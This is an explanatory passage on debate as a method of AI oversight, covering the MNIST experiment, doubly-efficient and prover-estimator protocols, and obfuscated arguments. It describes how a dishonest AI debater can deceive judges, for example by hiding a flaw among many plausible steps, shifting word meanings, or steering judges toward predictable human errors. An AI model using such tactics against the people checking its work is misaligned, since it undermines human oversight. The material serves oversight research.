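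That figure is close to the minimum for a question in which every bit matters. The guaranteed maximum, which can be higher, is log₂(m) + 3 bits, where m is the number of logic gates in a circuit that could judge the original debate. If m were the square of the question's length, the judge might have to read 43 bits, which is still very few. But the proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list testing with real language models as an open problem.

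The theory also depends on what debaters may say. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes a simplified game in which debaters can only reveal individual facts. The true answer wins if it depends on no more facts than each debater has turns. With one more fact, the result can be completely wrong in the worst case.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all forty of its bolts are sound. Each debater can show the judge ten bolts, and the judge initially thinks each bolt is equally likely to be sound or bad. After the honest debater shows ten sound bolts, the judge still thinks the chance that the other thirty are all sound is about one in a billion, so the liar can win by talking about something else. In the 2018 game, the honest debater could claim that all forty bolts are sound and challenge the liar to name a bad one, and the judge would need to inspect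 only that bolt. Kovařík and Carey agree that such broad claims seem critical to the success of debate.

### The digit experiment

The 2018 paper reports one measured experiment, in which debaters argued over a prediction that a picture showed a certain digit. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The debaters used search rather than language, because OpenAI considered the language models of the time too weak for the full game. Researchers have since tested debate with language models, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the results as mixed.

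The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and each judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of a picture. Irving and colleagues trained one judge on six randomly chosen non-black pixels per picture and another on four, then left both unchanged. With random pixels, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%.

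Both debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing non-black pixels until the judge had seen four or six. They could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge scored higher. To choose each move, the search program simulated 10,000 continuations and used the judge to evaluate how they ended.

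In the main version, the liar had to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed. The researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each picture and counted the picture as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. In a version easier for the liar, it named no digit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit.

| Pixels revealed | Accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar names a digit first | Honest wins, liar names no digit |
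|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

Naming the digit first made a large difference because the liar could no longer change its answer in response to the honest debater's pixels. The same may be true of explanations, since a predictor that has to state its reasons before the questions begin has less room to adapt them.

When the dishonest debater won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the ban on black pixels caused this, since the honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

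OpenAI suggests that the overall gain arose because a picture is more likely to contain convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. This is plausible for digits, but we can infer little from it about debaters who can make false statements, because no pixel in the experiment was false. Random pixels are also a weak comparison, because the 2018 results don't separate the effect of the contest from the effect of having someone choose helpful pixels. A later project, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, therefore set out to also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser tries to convince the judge.

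### The authors' worries

Irving and colleagues devote a long section of their paper to ways that debate could fail. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. The researchers suggest taking majority votes, selecting or training better judges, and finding out which questions people can't judge reliably.

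Voting helps only if the judges are right more often than not. The majority of five independent judges is right 68% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. A bias that most people share could easily make judges wrong more often than right. Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier, which would improve the judgments of people above some threshold of ability and worsen those of people below it. They did not know whether most people are above the threshold.

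A judge may also fail to understand the debate. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8, and the debaters narrow their dispute to a single logical step. The judge may be able to check that step without knowing the terms, just as anyone can see that if all As are Bs, then this A is a B. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this, and they leave the question of whether people can do it to experiments.

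Irving and Askell ran into a simpler problem in an informal debate about theoretical computer science. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and sided with the liar as a result. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In their next debate, they let a judge ask questions.

When a forecast rests on many weak reasons, one debater could summarise all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues say this works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure whether it works in general.

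Chance events are even harder to debate. Suppose Alice describes ten severe winters in a row to argue that the bridge will have to close. If each winter independently has a 10% chance of being severe, no single year in her story is implausible, but the whole sequence has a chance of one in ten billion. Bob could point out that severe winters shouldn't be this frequent, or he could describe an equally plausible future in which the bridge stays open. But Irving and colleagues doubt that there is always a statistic that exposes an unlikely story, and a dishonest debater could just as easily use a rival story against a reasonable forecast. They left this problem open.

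Some debates may never settle because the judge keeps agreeing with whoever spoke last. Researchers can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking how much the speaking order matters, since a debate is probably far from tracking the truth if reversing the order changes the debaters' scores considerably.

Irving and colleagues also acknowledge that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They consider rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but without an independent definition of honesty, the debaters could agree on a consistent set of lies. They rely on the opposing debater to expose manipulation, and on short statements that leave little room for it.

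An answer can also be correct but too complex to defend. Winning a debate about an answer may take more ability than finding it, so systems trained by debate could be weaker than those trained in other ways, and developers might not use them. Irving and colleagues reply that looking for counterarguments is a good way to think anyway, and that people may not want answers that nobody can explain. But refusing such answers from a predictor would mean giving up correct intuitions like those of the physicist who judges by eye how water will flow.

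The paper also lets a debater argue that a question is too hard to settle within the limit. That argument fails if the opponent then settles the question. The judge has to apply this rule strictly, since debate would be useless if claiming ignorance always won. But an opponent can fail to settle a question even when one side is plainly wrong. Researchers later found that a dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many plausible steps that, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the opponent can only guess where the flaw is.

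## Doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge checks one step of a long argument

In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need far more computing power than any real system has, for example to count the primes among 200-bit numbers. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a real system might use little computing power to tell a lie that another real system has too little to refute. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater has a winning strategy that it has enough computing power to carry out.

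### Two kinds of efficiency

A debate protocol is doubly efficient if it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge should need only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation is.

The limit on human judgements matters because experts' time is expensive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training an AI to draft contracts. Every passage matters because a misplaced comma can cost millions, but developers can't afford to have lawyers read a whole contract to grade each training example.

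The 2023 paper models human judgement as a black box, which computer scientists call an oracle. The oracle takes a short question, such as "Does this study have a clear methodological flaw?", and returns yes or no, and nobody needs to know how it reaches the answer. It can also represent other outside information, such as a sensor reading or web search results.

In the mathematical model, the debaters and the judge all consult the same black box. In practice, the debaters would use what they learned in training to predict a person's answers, and real people would answer only the judge's questions. A computation that contains a million judgements can therefore require only one from a real person.

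### One objection and one check

Let M be a list of instructions that takes T steps to carry out. Each step either applies a fixed rule to earlier results or asks a human a short question. Alice claims that M gives the answer "yes", and Bob disputes this.

1. Alice writes out the result of every step, including her predictions of the human answers.
2. Bob names one step that he considers wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier results it uses. If the step applies a rule, the judge applies the rule too. If it needs human judgement, the judge puts that one question to a person. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

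Suppose an engineer has 499 photographs of a bridge, and the bridge must close if at least 50 of them show deep corrosion. For each photograph, Alice writes one line about whether it shows deep corrosion and one line with the running count. Two more lines compare the final count with 50 and give the answer, so her argument has 1,000 steps. Only 49 of the photographs show deep corrosion. Photograph 206 shows a brown water stain, but at step 411 Alice writes "deep corrosion". Her count ends at 50, so she concludes that the bridge must close.

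Bob carries out the same instructions and compares the two records. They first differ at step 411, so he names that step. The judge looks at photograph 206, sees a stain and rules for Bob. This took the judge one minute, and it would still take one minute if there were a million photographs. Checking every photograph at a minute each would have taken more than eight hours.

Bob has to name the step where the error enters. From step 412 on, every count in Alice's record is one too high, but each count still follows from the lines before it. If Bob named step 412, the judge would find that Alice had added correctly, and she would win.

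He also gets only one objection, so if he names a sound step, Alice wins with the false step still in her record. Alice can lose even when her answer is right. If 60 photographs showed deep corrosion, the bridge would have to close, but she would still lose the debate because of the false line about photograph 206. Her defeat shows that the explanation contains a false step, but not that the prediction is wrong.

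### Why the proof works

If the correct answer is "yes", Alice can carry out the instructions once and write down the results. Every line then follows from earlier ones, so the judge will accept whichever line Bob names. If the correct answer is "no" and Alice's record ends in "yes", at least one line must be wrong. The first wrong line doesn't follow from the correct lines before it, so the judge will reject it. Bob can find this line by carrying out the instructions once himself.

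For a computation of T steps whose questions to human judgement are l bits long, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

- an honest debater needs O(T log T) steps,
- the judge needs O(l log T) steps,
- the judge uses O(1) human judgements.

The notation O(...) means "at most a fixed multiple of", so O(1) means at most a constant, which is one in the protocol above. The factor log T comes from keeping track of positions in the record. T can grow as any fixed power of the question's length, so the theorem covers every polynomial-time computation that uses human judgement.

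The theorem assumes that the debaters can predict human answers perfectly, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept may overestimate AI systems. It also assumes that the human answer on the disputed step is correct, and that the honest debater can carry out all T steps. Finally, it needs Bob to object when Alice gets a step wrong, because his silence counts as agreement. This matters even more after training, when Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debates without any people and trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects.

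In an extended version, Alice first proposes a solution with a written justification, so nobody has to supply the instructions in advance. M becomes the task of checking that each step of the justification is clearly correct. This version is the closest to a deep dive, since a predictor's explanation is also a justification that somebody wants to check. However, the guarantee about how much computation Alice needs applies only once she has the justification, and finding it may take her far longer than defending it.

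### Why Alice can't change her record

The judge reads only one small part of Alice's record, so Alice must not be able to alter that part after hearing Bob's objection. Cross-examination prevents this by letting the judge and the debaters question copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. With a language model, this only requires removing the debate's earlier messages before asking the question. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen Bob's objection about photograph 206 can't tailor its answer to that objection.

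*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates that people held at OpenAI in 2019, introduced the technique to deal with ambiguity. One debate concerned an iceberg with a large air bubble inside. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the water spills over. This debater used "the iceberg" to mean only the ice when the opponent questioned the displacement, but the ice and the air together when the opponent questioned the spill.

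An earlier copy of the debater has to say which meaning it intends before it knows which one will help. If its answers are consistent, the opponent can attack whichever claim is false under that meaning, and if they vary, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. The Scientist AI's Predictor should be easy to question this way because it keeps no memory between queries.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol that resembles the game about counting primes and doesn't use cross-examination. Alice describes the complete state of the work at the halfway point, Bob chooses the half that he thinks contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step remains. For 1,000 steps, this takes about ten rounds. The judge has to read each description in full, so the reading is short only if the work needs little memory. In the bridge example, the state is a photograph number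 and a count. For a review with detailed notes on hundreds of studies, the judge would have to read all the notes each time.

### Counting the bits that a judge reads

The 2026 paper *Debate is efficient with your time* calls the number of bits a judge must read the "debate query complexity" of a problem, and it keeps this number low by the same method of one objection and one check. Suppose a calculation runs on a circuit of 1,000 logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate he says is wrong, which takes 10 bits. The judge then reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, which take 3 more bits, and checks them against the gate's rule. The total is 13 bits, most of which identify the gate. For a million gates, the total would be 23 bits.

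The logarithmic limit on this number holds for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. In their main theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the converse, that debate can efficiently decide every problem with this limit. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed hint for each question length. If the judge of an ordinary debate would have to do a long calculation to reach a verdict, Alice writes out that calculation and Bob points to one gate in it, which is the only step the judge checks.

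The judge can't easily read much less. A judge who reads 10 bits, choosing each place based on the bits already read, can look in only 1,023 places. If the answer depends on more bits of the question than that, the judge will sometimes be wrong. Choosing places at random saves very little, since even a judge who may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log₂(n) − 3 bits when all n bits of the question matter. But nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs as many as log₂(n) + 6 bits, and such a proof would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

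These figures are a poor measure of human effort. "Photograph 206 shows deep corrosion" is a single bit in Alice's record, but someone has to look at the photograph to check it. The 2026 analysis contains no black box for human judgement and lists adding one as an open problem. The general result also assumes, again, that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't guarantee that a debater with limited computing power could argue honestly.

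### When people disagree about a step

People often give different answers to the same question. The 2023 paper therefore extends the protocol to a black box that returns "yes" with some probability. The example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions are to find the studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically. If Alice wants to discard a study, she has to state how likely a person is to find a clear flaw in it, say, 3/4.

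The later steps depend on whether the study stays in, so the debaters need a single answer that neither of them can choose. Each asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so 0.62 and 0.51 give 0.13. This is below 0.75, so they continue as if the study has a flaw. The result is random as long as either number is. Neither debater can adjust its number to the other's, because the numbers come from separate copies.

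Bob can stop the process at any step where he thinks Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then asks many people whether they see a flaw, and Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to 3/4. If Bob never objects, the final answer stands.

Because chance now plays a part, the honest debater can no longer win every time. If the instructions lead to the right answer with probability at least 2/3, the judge reaches it with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 99%. The authors also verified a slightly different version of this theorem with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

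The theorem also requires a limit on how much small errors in the probabilities can add up over a long computation. If every probability in the black box shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K × δ, for some number K. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with K², so it is constant only if K stays the same as the computations get longer.

For some ordinary arguments, K is very large. If an argument has 1,000 steps that must all pass, and people accept each step 99.99% of the time, the whole argument passes about 90% of the time. If they accept each step 99.9% of the time, it passes about 37% of the time. A change of 0.09 percentage points per step moves the result by 54 points, so K is at least about 600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the theorem saves much work only when K is much smaller than √T, which here is about 32. Explanations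 in which every link must hold, like the one about colds, are therefore a bad fit once they are long and people disagree about the links.

Even for K = 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million human answers to settle one objection, because Alice's probability has to be right to within a sixth of a percentage point. The constants seem to have been chosen to keep the proof simple, and a tighter proof could probably lower this number a lot. The proof establishes that the number doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but it could still be far more than any developer would pay for.

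### When people are wrong about a step

Keeping the number of judgements constant doesn't help much if the judgements are wrong. Suppose that inspectors misjudge 1% of photographs, or about five of the 499. If photograph 206 is one of them, the judge will repeat the mistake in Alice's record and reject Bob's objection. A dishonest debater that can predict human errors would choose such a photograph, so a 1% error rate could lead to a wrong verdict every time.

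*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the British government's AI Security Institute, proposes letting Bob overwrite the human answers to a small fraction of questions. Alice can then win only if her conclusion survives the changes. If the fraction is 1%, Bob can reverse four of the 499 answers, so only a count of 54 or more would survive. Alice therefore could not establish that a bridge with 51 photographs showing bad corrosion must close, even though it must.

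The analysis behind this rule again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The rule also depends on which questions the 1% refers to. People may be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally face but wrong about most of the strange questions that trained debaters would steer them towards.

The judge may not need Bob if the conclusion would hold despite some wrong answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether developers can count on having two equally capable AI systems, one of which is truthful. The 2023 theorem requires an honest debater but not equal ability, since the honest debater only has to have enough compute for the T steps. Chen and colleagues design protocols with a single AI for computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the black box's answers are wrong.

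The judge can check such a computation by sampling. If the result can be wrong only when at least 5% of the answers are wrong, 59 random checks will find a wrong answer with 95% probability. The actual protocols are more complicated because the AI might also ask the black box the wrong questions. In some, the AI must first send checksums, short codes computed from its record, so that it can't freely rewrite the record later.

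Sampling fails when a single false answer can change the result. In the original bridge example, ten random checks would find photograph 206 only 2% of the time, while Bob finds it every time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol with a single AI can work for every computation that consults a black box. A peer reviewer who questions claims at random faces the same limit, and she can do better only if she has some idea where the explanation is likely to be wrong.

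### Which explanations people could check in full

The debaters must be able to write out their reasoning so that careful people could check all of it, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as both a key requirement and a limitation. Debate can save people most of the time needed for checking, but it doesn't help if they can't judge the disputed step.

Predictions made by an explicit method usually meet the requirement. Examples are the rule about photographs, the caffeine review, a calculation of the load on a bridge, and a base rate computed from a list of past cases. Much of the research behind the cold forecast would also meet it if the system kept a full record. For example, a judge could quickly settle whether the system reported the ultraviolet trial correctly.

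The step from the four reasons to 7% is different because nothing in the reasons makes 7% right and 12% wrong, so the judge has no rule to apply. Asking many people doesn't solve this, because a poll measures how many of them would say yes, not how likely the event is. The Predictor's estimate that a bridge with fast corrosion has an 80% chance of closing could be exactly right even if 95% of engineers expect such a bridge to close. The black box can also stand for records, so a judge could look up similar bridges and count how many closed, but there are no comparable records for halving the rate of colds by 2040.

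Combining evidence is also difficult to check. Suppose the odds that corrosion is fast start out even, and each of three reports would double them on its own. If the reports are independent, the odds become 8 to 1, or 89%. If all three relied on the same sensor, together they may be worth no more than one report, which gives 2 to 1, or 67%. In both cases, the reports can be accurate and the multiplication correct. Bob can object to the step that treats the reports as independent. This narrows the dispute to one step, as the protocol intends, but that step contains the whole difficulty, and the judge may be no better at deciding it than before.

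In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues discuss this problem for assessments of whether an AI system is safe, which may rest on many studies with shared assumptions. They warn that debate may not work for these assessments because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. They also count such assessments among the tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

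When the Predictor answers directly, it leaves no written reasoning to check. Barnes and colleagues found a similar problem with human debaters, who were given a question about a slinky, a toy made from a loose metal spring. Videos showed clearly what the slinky did, but none of the debaters could find a convincing explanation. The researchers avoided such questions afterwards because they did not expect debate to work when a debater's only justification is having seen the evidence.

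*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a later explanation of the 2023 theorem, considers whether a version that people can check always exists. In principle it probably does, because under the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held assumption in computer science, a simple step-by-step machine can carry out any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown can still be far too large. If the version for people takes the square of the AI's number of steps, a million steps become a trillion. An AI may also have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, and a justification that people could check might be as long as the data. The honest debater would have to write all of this out, so the guarantee would be useless in practice.

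The debaters could instead start from the AI's own short argument and expand only the step that Bob disputes. If the argument has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps that people can check, Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But Bob must know which of the original 1,000 steps is false, and a dishonest Alice can sometimes construct an argument in which neither of them knows.

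## Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Researchers at OpenAI encountered such arguments in 2019 and 2020, when they held debates between people to test whether the 2018 game would work in ordinary language. They kept changing the rules to stop the tricks that dishonest debaters used. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a trick they had no remedy for, the obfuscated argument.

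### Debates between people

Two people who understood physics stood in for the AI systems, and a judge with no understanding of physics had to choose between their answers. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics.

Barnes and colleagues at first wanted judges to do better than crowd workers who saw no debate or only one side's explanation. But even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable, and the researchers decided that honesty needed a clear advantage. They raised the target to judges choosing correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Later, they accepted only judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question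 wrong.

The team mostly tested new rules on itself and looked for ways to break them. Its reports therefore show what can go wrong in a debate, but not how often. Besides cross-examination, the main changes were these:

| What went wrong | New rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater dodged questions and steered away from weak points | Debaters state separate claims and objections, and the next round is about only one of them |
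| True claims together suggested something false | Debaters may also argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| A debater returned to the same question again and again | Choosing the topic of the next round costs part of the debater's score |
| Overconfident claims usually beat accurate ones | Debaters maximise their average score, not their number of wins |

The last problem arises, for example, when the right probability is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The event happens 98% of the time, and the dishonest debater then looks better. Under the new rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the exaggeration gains 0.02 points when the event happens and loses 5.3 points when it doesn't, so it loses on average.

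Another rule dealt with claims that depend on each other. An honest debater may know that two claims can't both be true but not know which is false. If she gives each a probability of 50%, the judge never learns that they conflict. Barnes and Christiano therefore had debaters state the probability of the second claim assuming the first is true, which here is 0%.

### How to hide a flaw from everyone

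Suppose a bridge is safe, and Alice has to argue that it must close. She picks a fact that neither debater knows and that is about as likely to be true as false, such as whether a repair crew once used untreated bolts. She then makes two claims:

- The crew used untreated bolts.
- If the crew used untreated bolts, the bridge must close.

Together they imply that the bridge must close. Since it is safe, exactly one of them is false, but Bob would have to know about the bolts to say which. (In logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.)

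If Bob challenges either claim, Alice splits it in the same way. For each split, she picks a new claim that must be true if the challenged claim is true, and otherwise has even odds of being true. Splitting every claim in the argument doubles the number of claims, so there are 128 after seven rounds, but only one is false at any stage. Barnes and Christiano show that suitable claims always exist in formal logic, so Alice can make the argument as long as she likes. In ordinary language, the odds need only be roughly right.

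They also give an example from cryptography. A quick test can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false. But if Bob could always tell which, he could find the factors, and for large enough numbers nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time.

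Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a real debate. Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than running the test, so his failure to find the error means little. The physics debates worried them more because they saw no similar way to explain a failure to find the flaw. They thought they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including those about a train on a circular track and a ball on a string.

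Honest arguments could look just as suspicious. When the researchers wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, each already had around 30 claims. The largest disagreement at the lowest level was between about 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. The claim that nobody could find the flaws rests largely on the researchers' own judgement. A reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, and the reply was "Not systematically".

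### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps that must all hold, and one of them is wrong, but nobody knows which. Each step then looks 99% likely to be right. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, and she has to check 95 different steps to have a 95% chance.

She learns little from successful checks. If she starts by thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have one hidden flaw, ten successful checks raise her confidence that it is sound from 50% to only 53%, and fifty raise it to 67%.

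In the 2023 protocol, Bob could find the error by carrying out every step himself. Here the steps depend on facts he doesn't know, so he can only say "I cannot find the error, but there must be one". A dishonest Bob can say the same about a sound argument, and the first half of his sentence will be true because there is no error to find. Alice can also truthfully say she knows of no wrong step, whether or not her argument is sound.

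The judge learns nothing from a debater's failure to find the error. If she rules for Alice whenever Bob can't name a false step, Alice can win with any argument that is long enough, but if she rules for Bob, no long argument can succeed, even a good one. Bob might persuade her that Alice's kind of argument would hide a flaw even from an expert, but his reason may be an intuition he developed by solving many similar problems and can't put into words.

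A deep dive has the same weakness, because more detail about the steps an engineer examines doesn't help her find a flaw in the others. She could ask about ten of the hundred steps behind a prediction, get ten correct and well-supported answers, and still have a 90% chance of having missed the flaw.

She could learn more by asking how likely it is that all 100 steps hold. If each step is 99% likely to hold, the answer can be anywhere from 0% to 99%. It is 0% if it is certain that exactly one step is wrong, about 37% if errors are independent, and 99% if the steps either all hold or all fail. An honest system that had detected the hidden flaw would answer 0%. A system optimized to win would give a high number, and checking a few steps would probably not show that the number was wrong.

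Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support only arguments that are short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or so robust that they fail only if they have many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

### Making the prover find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) shifts the burden of finding an error from Bob to Alice. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits it into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only states probabilities.

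1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability of "yes". Alice earns an opening reward in proportion to the probability Bob gave her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's number is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the question into a few claims, and an agreed rule says what answer follows from them.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false claims is.
4. The rule turns these numbers into a new probability for the question. If it differs from Bob's earlier number in the direction Alice named, she earns the difference. If it differs in the opposite direction, she pays it.
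5. Alice chooses one of the claims, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. At the lowest level, a person decides whether the chosen claim is true. Alice again earns or pays the gap between the truth and Bob's number.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The stakes grow by a fixed factor ρ from each stage to the next, and the final check has a weight of 1. (The protocol draws random truth values from Bob's probabilities, so the rewards described here are averages.)

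Suppose a bridge must close if at least two of its three girders are badly corroded, and all three are. The right factor for this rule is 1.5, which gives the opening a weight of 4/9 and the split a weight of 2/3. Alice truthfully says the bridge must close. Bob can agree, or lie and say the probability that it must close is only 20%.

| What Bob does | Opening | Split | Final check | Alice's total |
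|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct probabilities throughout | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Says 20%, then tells the truth about the girders | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Says 20%, then gives numbers that fit it | 0.09 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

Bob can give each girder at most a 47% chance of being corroded if he is to stay consistent with 20%. Alice says this is too low, and a person inspects a girder and finds corrosion. The lie lowers Bob's penalty by 0.36 at the opening but raises it by 0.53 later.

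Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with the 100-step argument. Bob says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is 99% likely to be right. These claims are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the split. She has to choose a step and say whether 99% is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she gains 0.01 in 99% of cases and loses 0.99 in the other 1%, which averages to zero. Bob no longer needs to know where the flaw is, and Alice can expect to gain only if she knows more about the steps than Bob's probabilities reflect.

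### The guarantee and the price of stability

The theorem has separate parts for honest and dishonest provers. If Alice can correctly answer every claim in her argument and the argument is stable, she earns on average at least 1/ρ^(d+1) however Bob plays, where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With one split and ρ = 1.5, this lower bound is the 0.44 from the example.

If Alice is sometimes dishonest, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to what an honest Alice would earn, multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. He needs more computing power than she does, but the theorem limits how much more. An Alice who answers 70% of questions correctly would earn about 70% of the honest reward, so training should push her towards correct answers.

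An argument is stable if small errors in its claims can't cause a large error in its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if, when each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective, say 60 of 90. The drug would lose its majority only if at least 15 of the 60 were wrong. If 15 errors fall on the 60 at random, each study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong but the majority is certain to be lost, so ρ is 4.

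For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. The protocol can still use a factor of 100, but with one split the honest reward is only 1/10,000, which training could easily fail to detect. With a factor of 4, the opening is worth 0.0625. Bob can then falsely claim that a sound argument has one hidden flaw, which avoids a loss of 0.0625 and incurs one of 0.01.

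The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, but it limits what a dishonest Alice can earn whether or not the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting correct arguments the safer way to fail. They hope that many empirical questions have stable arguments, and suggest that debaters prove precise mathematical claims in Lean instead.

A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem. The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, and the revision uses the overall probability that each claim is wrong.

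The theorem is also limited to average earnings over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right answer about one particular bridge. It shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody can run it. Training has to find him some other way, and the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update of Alice.

Bob may also have to be very large. The proof's upper limit on Bob's size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. This factor is 512 for three claims, about a billion for ten and about 10^81 for the 90 drug studies. A much smaller Bob might be enough in practice, but the theorem, which is meant for splits into only a few claims, doesn't guarantee that.

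### The estimator and the Predictor

Bob's task resembles that of the Scientist AI's Predictor, which assigns probabilities to the latent statements in its own explanations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the Scientist AI only to note that their protocol lacks its Bayesian structure, so any closer comparison is an inference from the two designs.

In both systems, one component proposes claims and another estimates how likely they are. The Explainer has roughly Alice's role, and the Predictor has Bob's. But Alice earns a reward when she exposes a contradiction in Bob's probabilities, while the Explainer gets no reward for exposing one in the Predictor's. The Scientist AI relies on its training objective to remove contradictions and on users to notice any that remain.

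Bob's probabilities are good enough if Alice can't tell them from the truth. The Predictor must meet a stricter standard, because its probabilities should match what the data support. Neither has to know where a flaw is. A good Predictor could, like Bob, give each step of the 100-step argument a 99% probability and the whole argument 0%. Users should therefore ask for the probability that an entire explanation holds, as well as the probability of each part.

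This works less well when the Predictor is mistaken. Bob evaluates someone else's argument, and in the hard cases he already knows its conclusion is false, whereas the Predictor evaluates an explanation of its own prediction. If bad data led it to overestimate how fast corrosion is, the same data will probably make it too confident in every step that supports this estimate, and in the explanation as a whole.

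### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition but removes two other limitations. Its guarantee holds for every question rather than on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the estimator in the earlier protocol may have to adapt to a particular Alice in complicated ways.

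Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. If Bob shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a part at random, and they repeat the process with it until they reach a claim a person can judge.

Suppose Alice argues that most studies support a drug because 60 of 90 do. If her conclusion is false, at least 15 of the 60 must be misreported, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of finding a false claim by checking one at random. If she says that 50 of 99 studies support it, a single false claim could reverse the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rule against sensitive arguments therefore disqualifies her. When some parts of an argument matter more than others, Bob calculates how often to choose each one.

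The chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ at each level. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice, and 191 repetitions have a 95% chance. If each split had 99 parts, checking every part instead would mean judging about 970,000 claims.

Bob has to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which part is false. A peer reviewer with no rival answer could probably use the same method if the predictor commits to its claims and to a rule for combining them before the reviewer chooses what to check. Many forecasts, including the one about colds, have no such rule.

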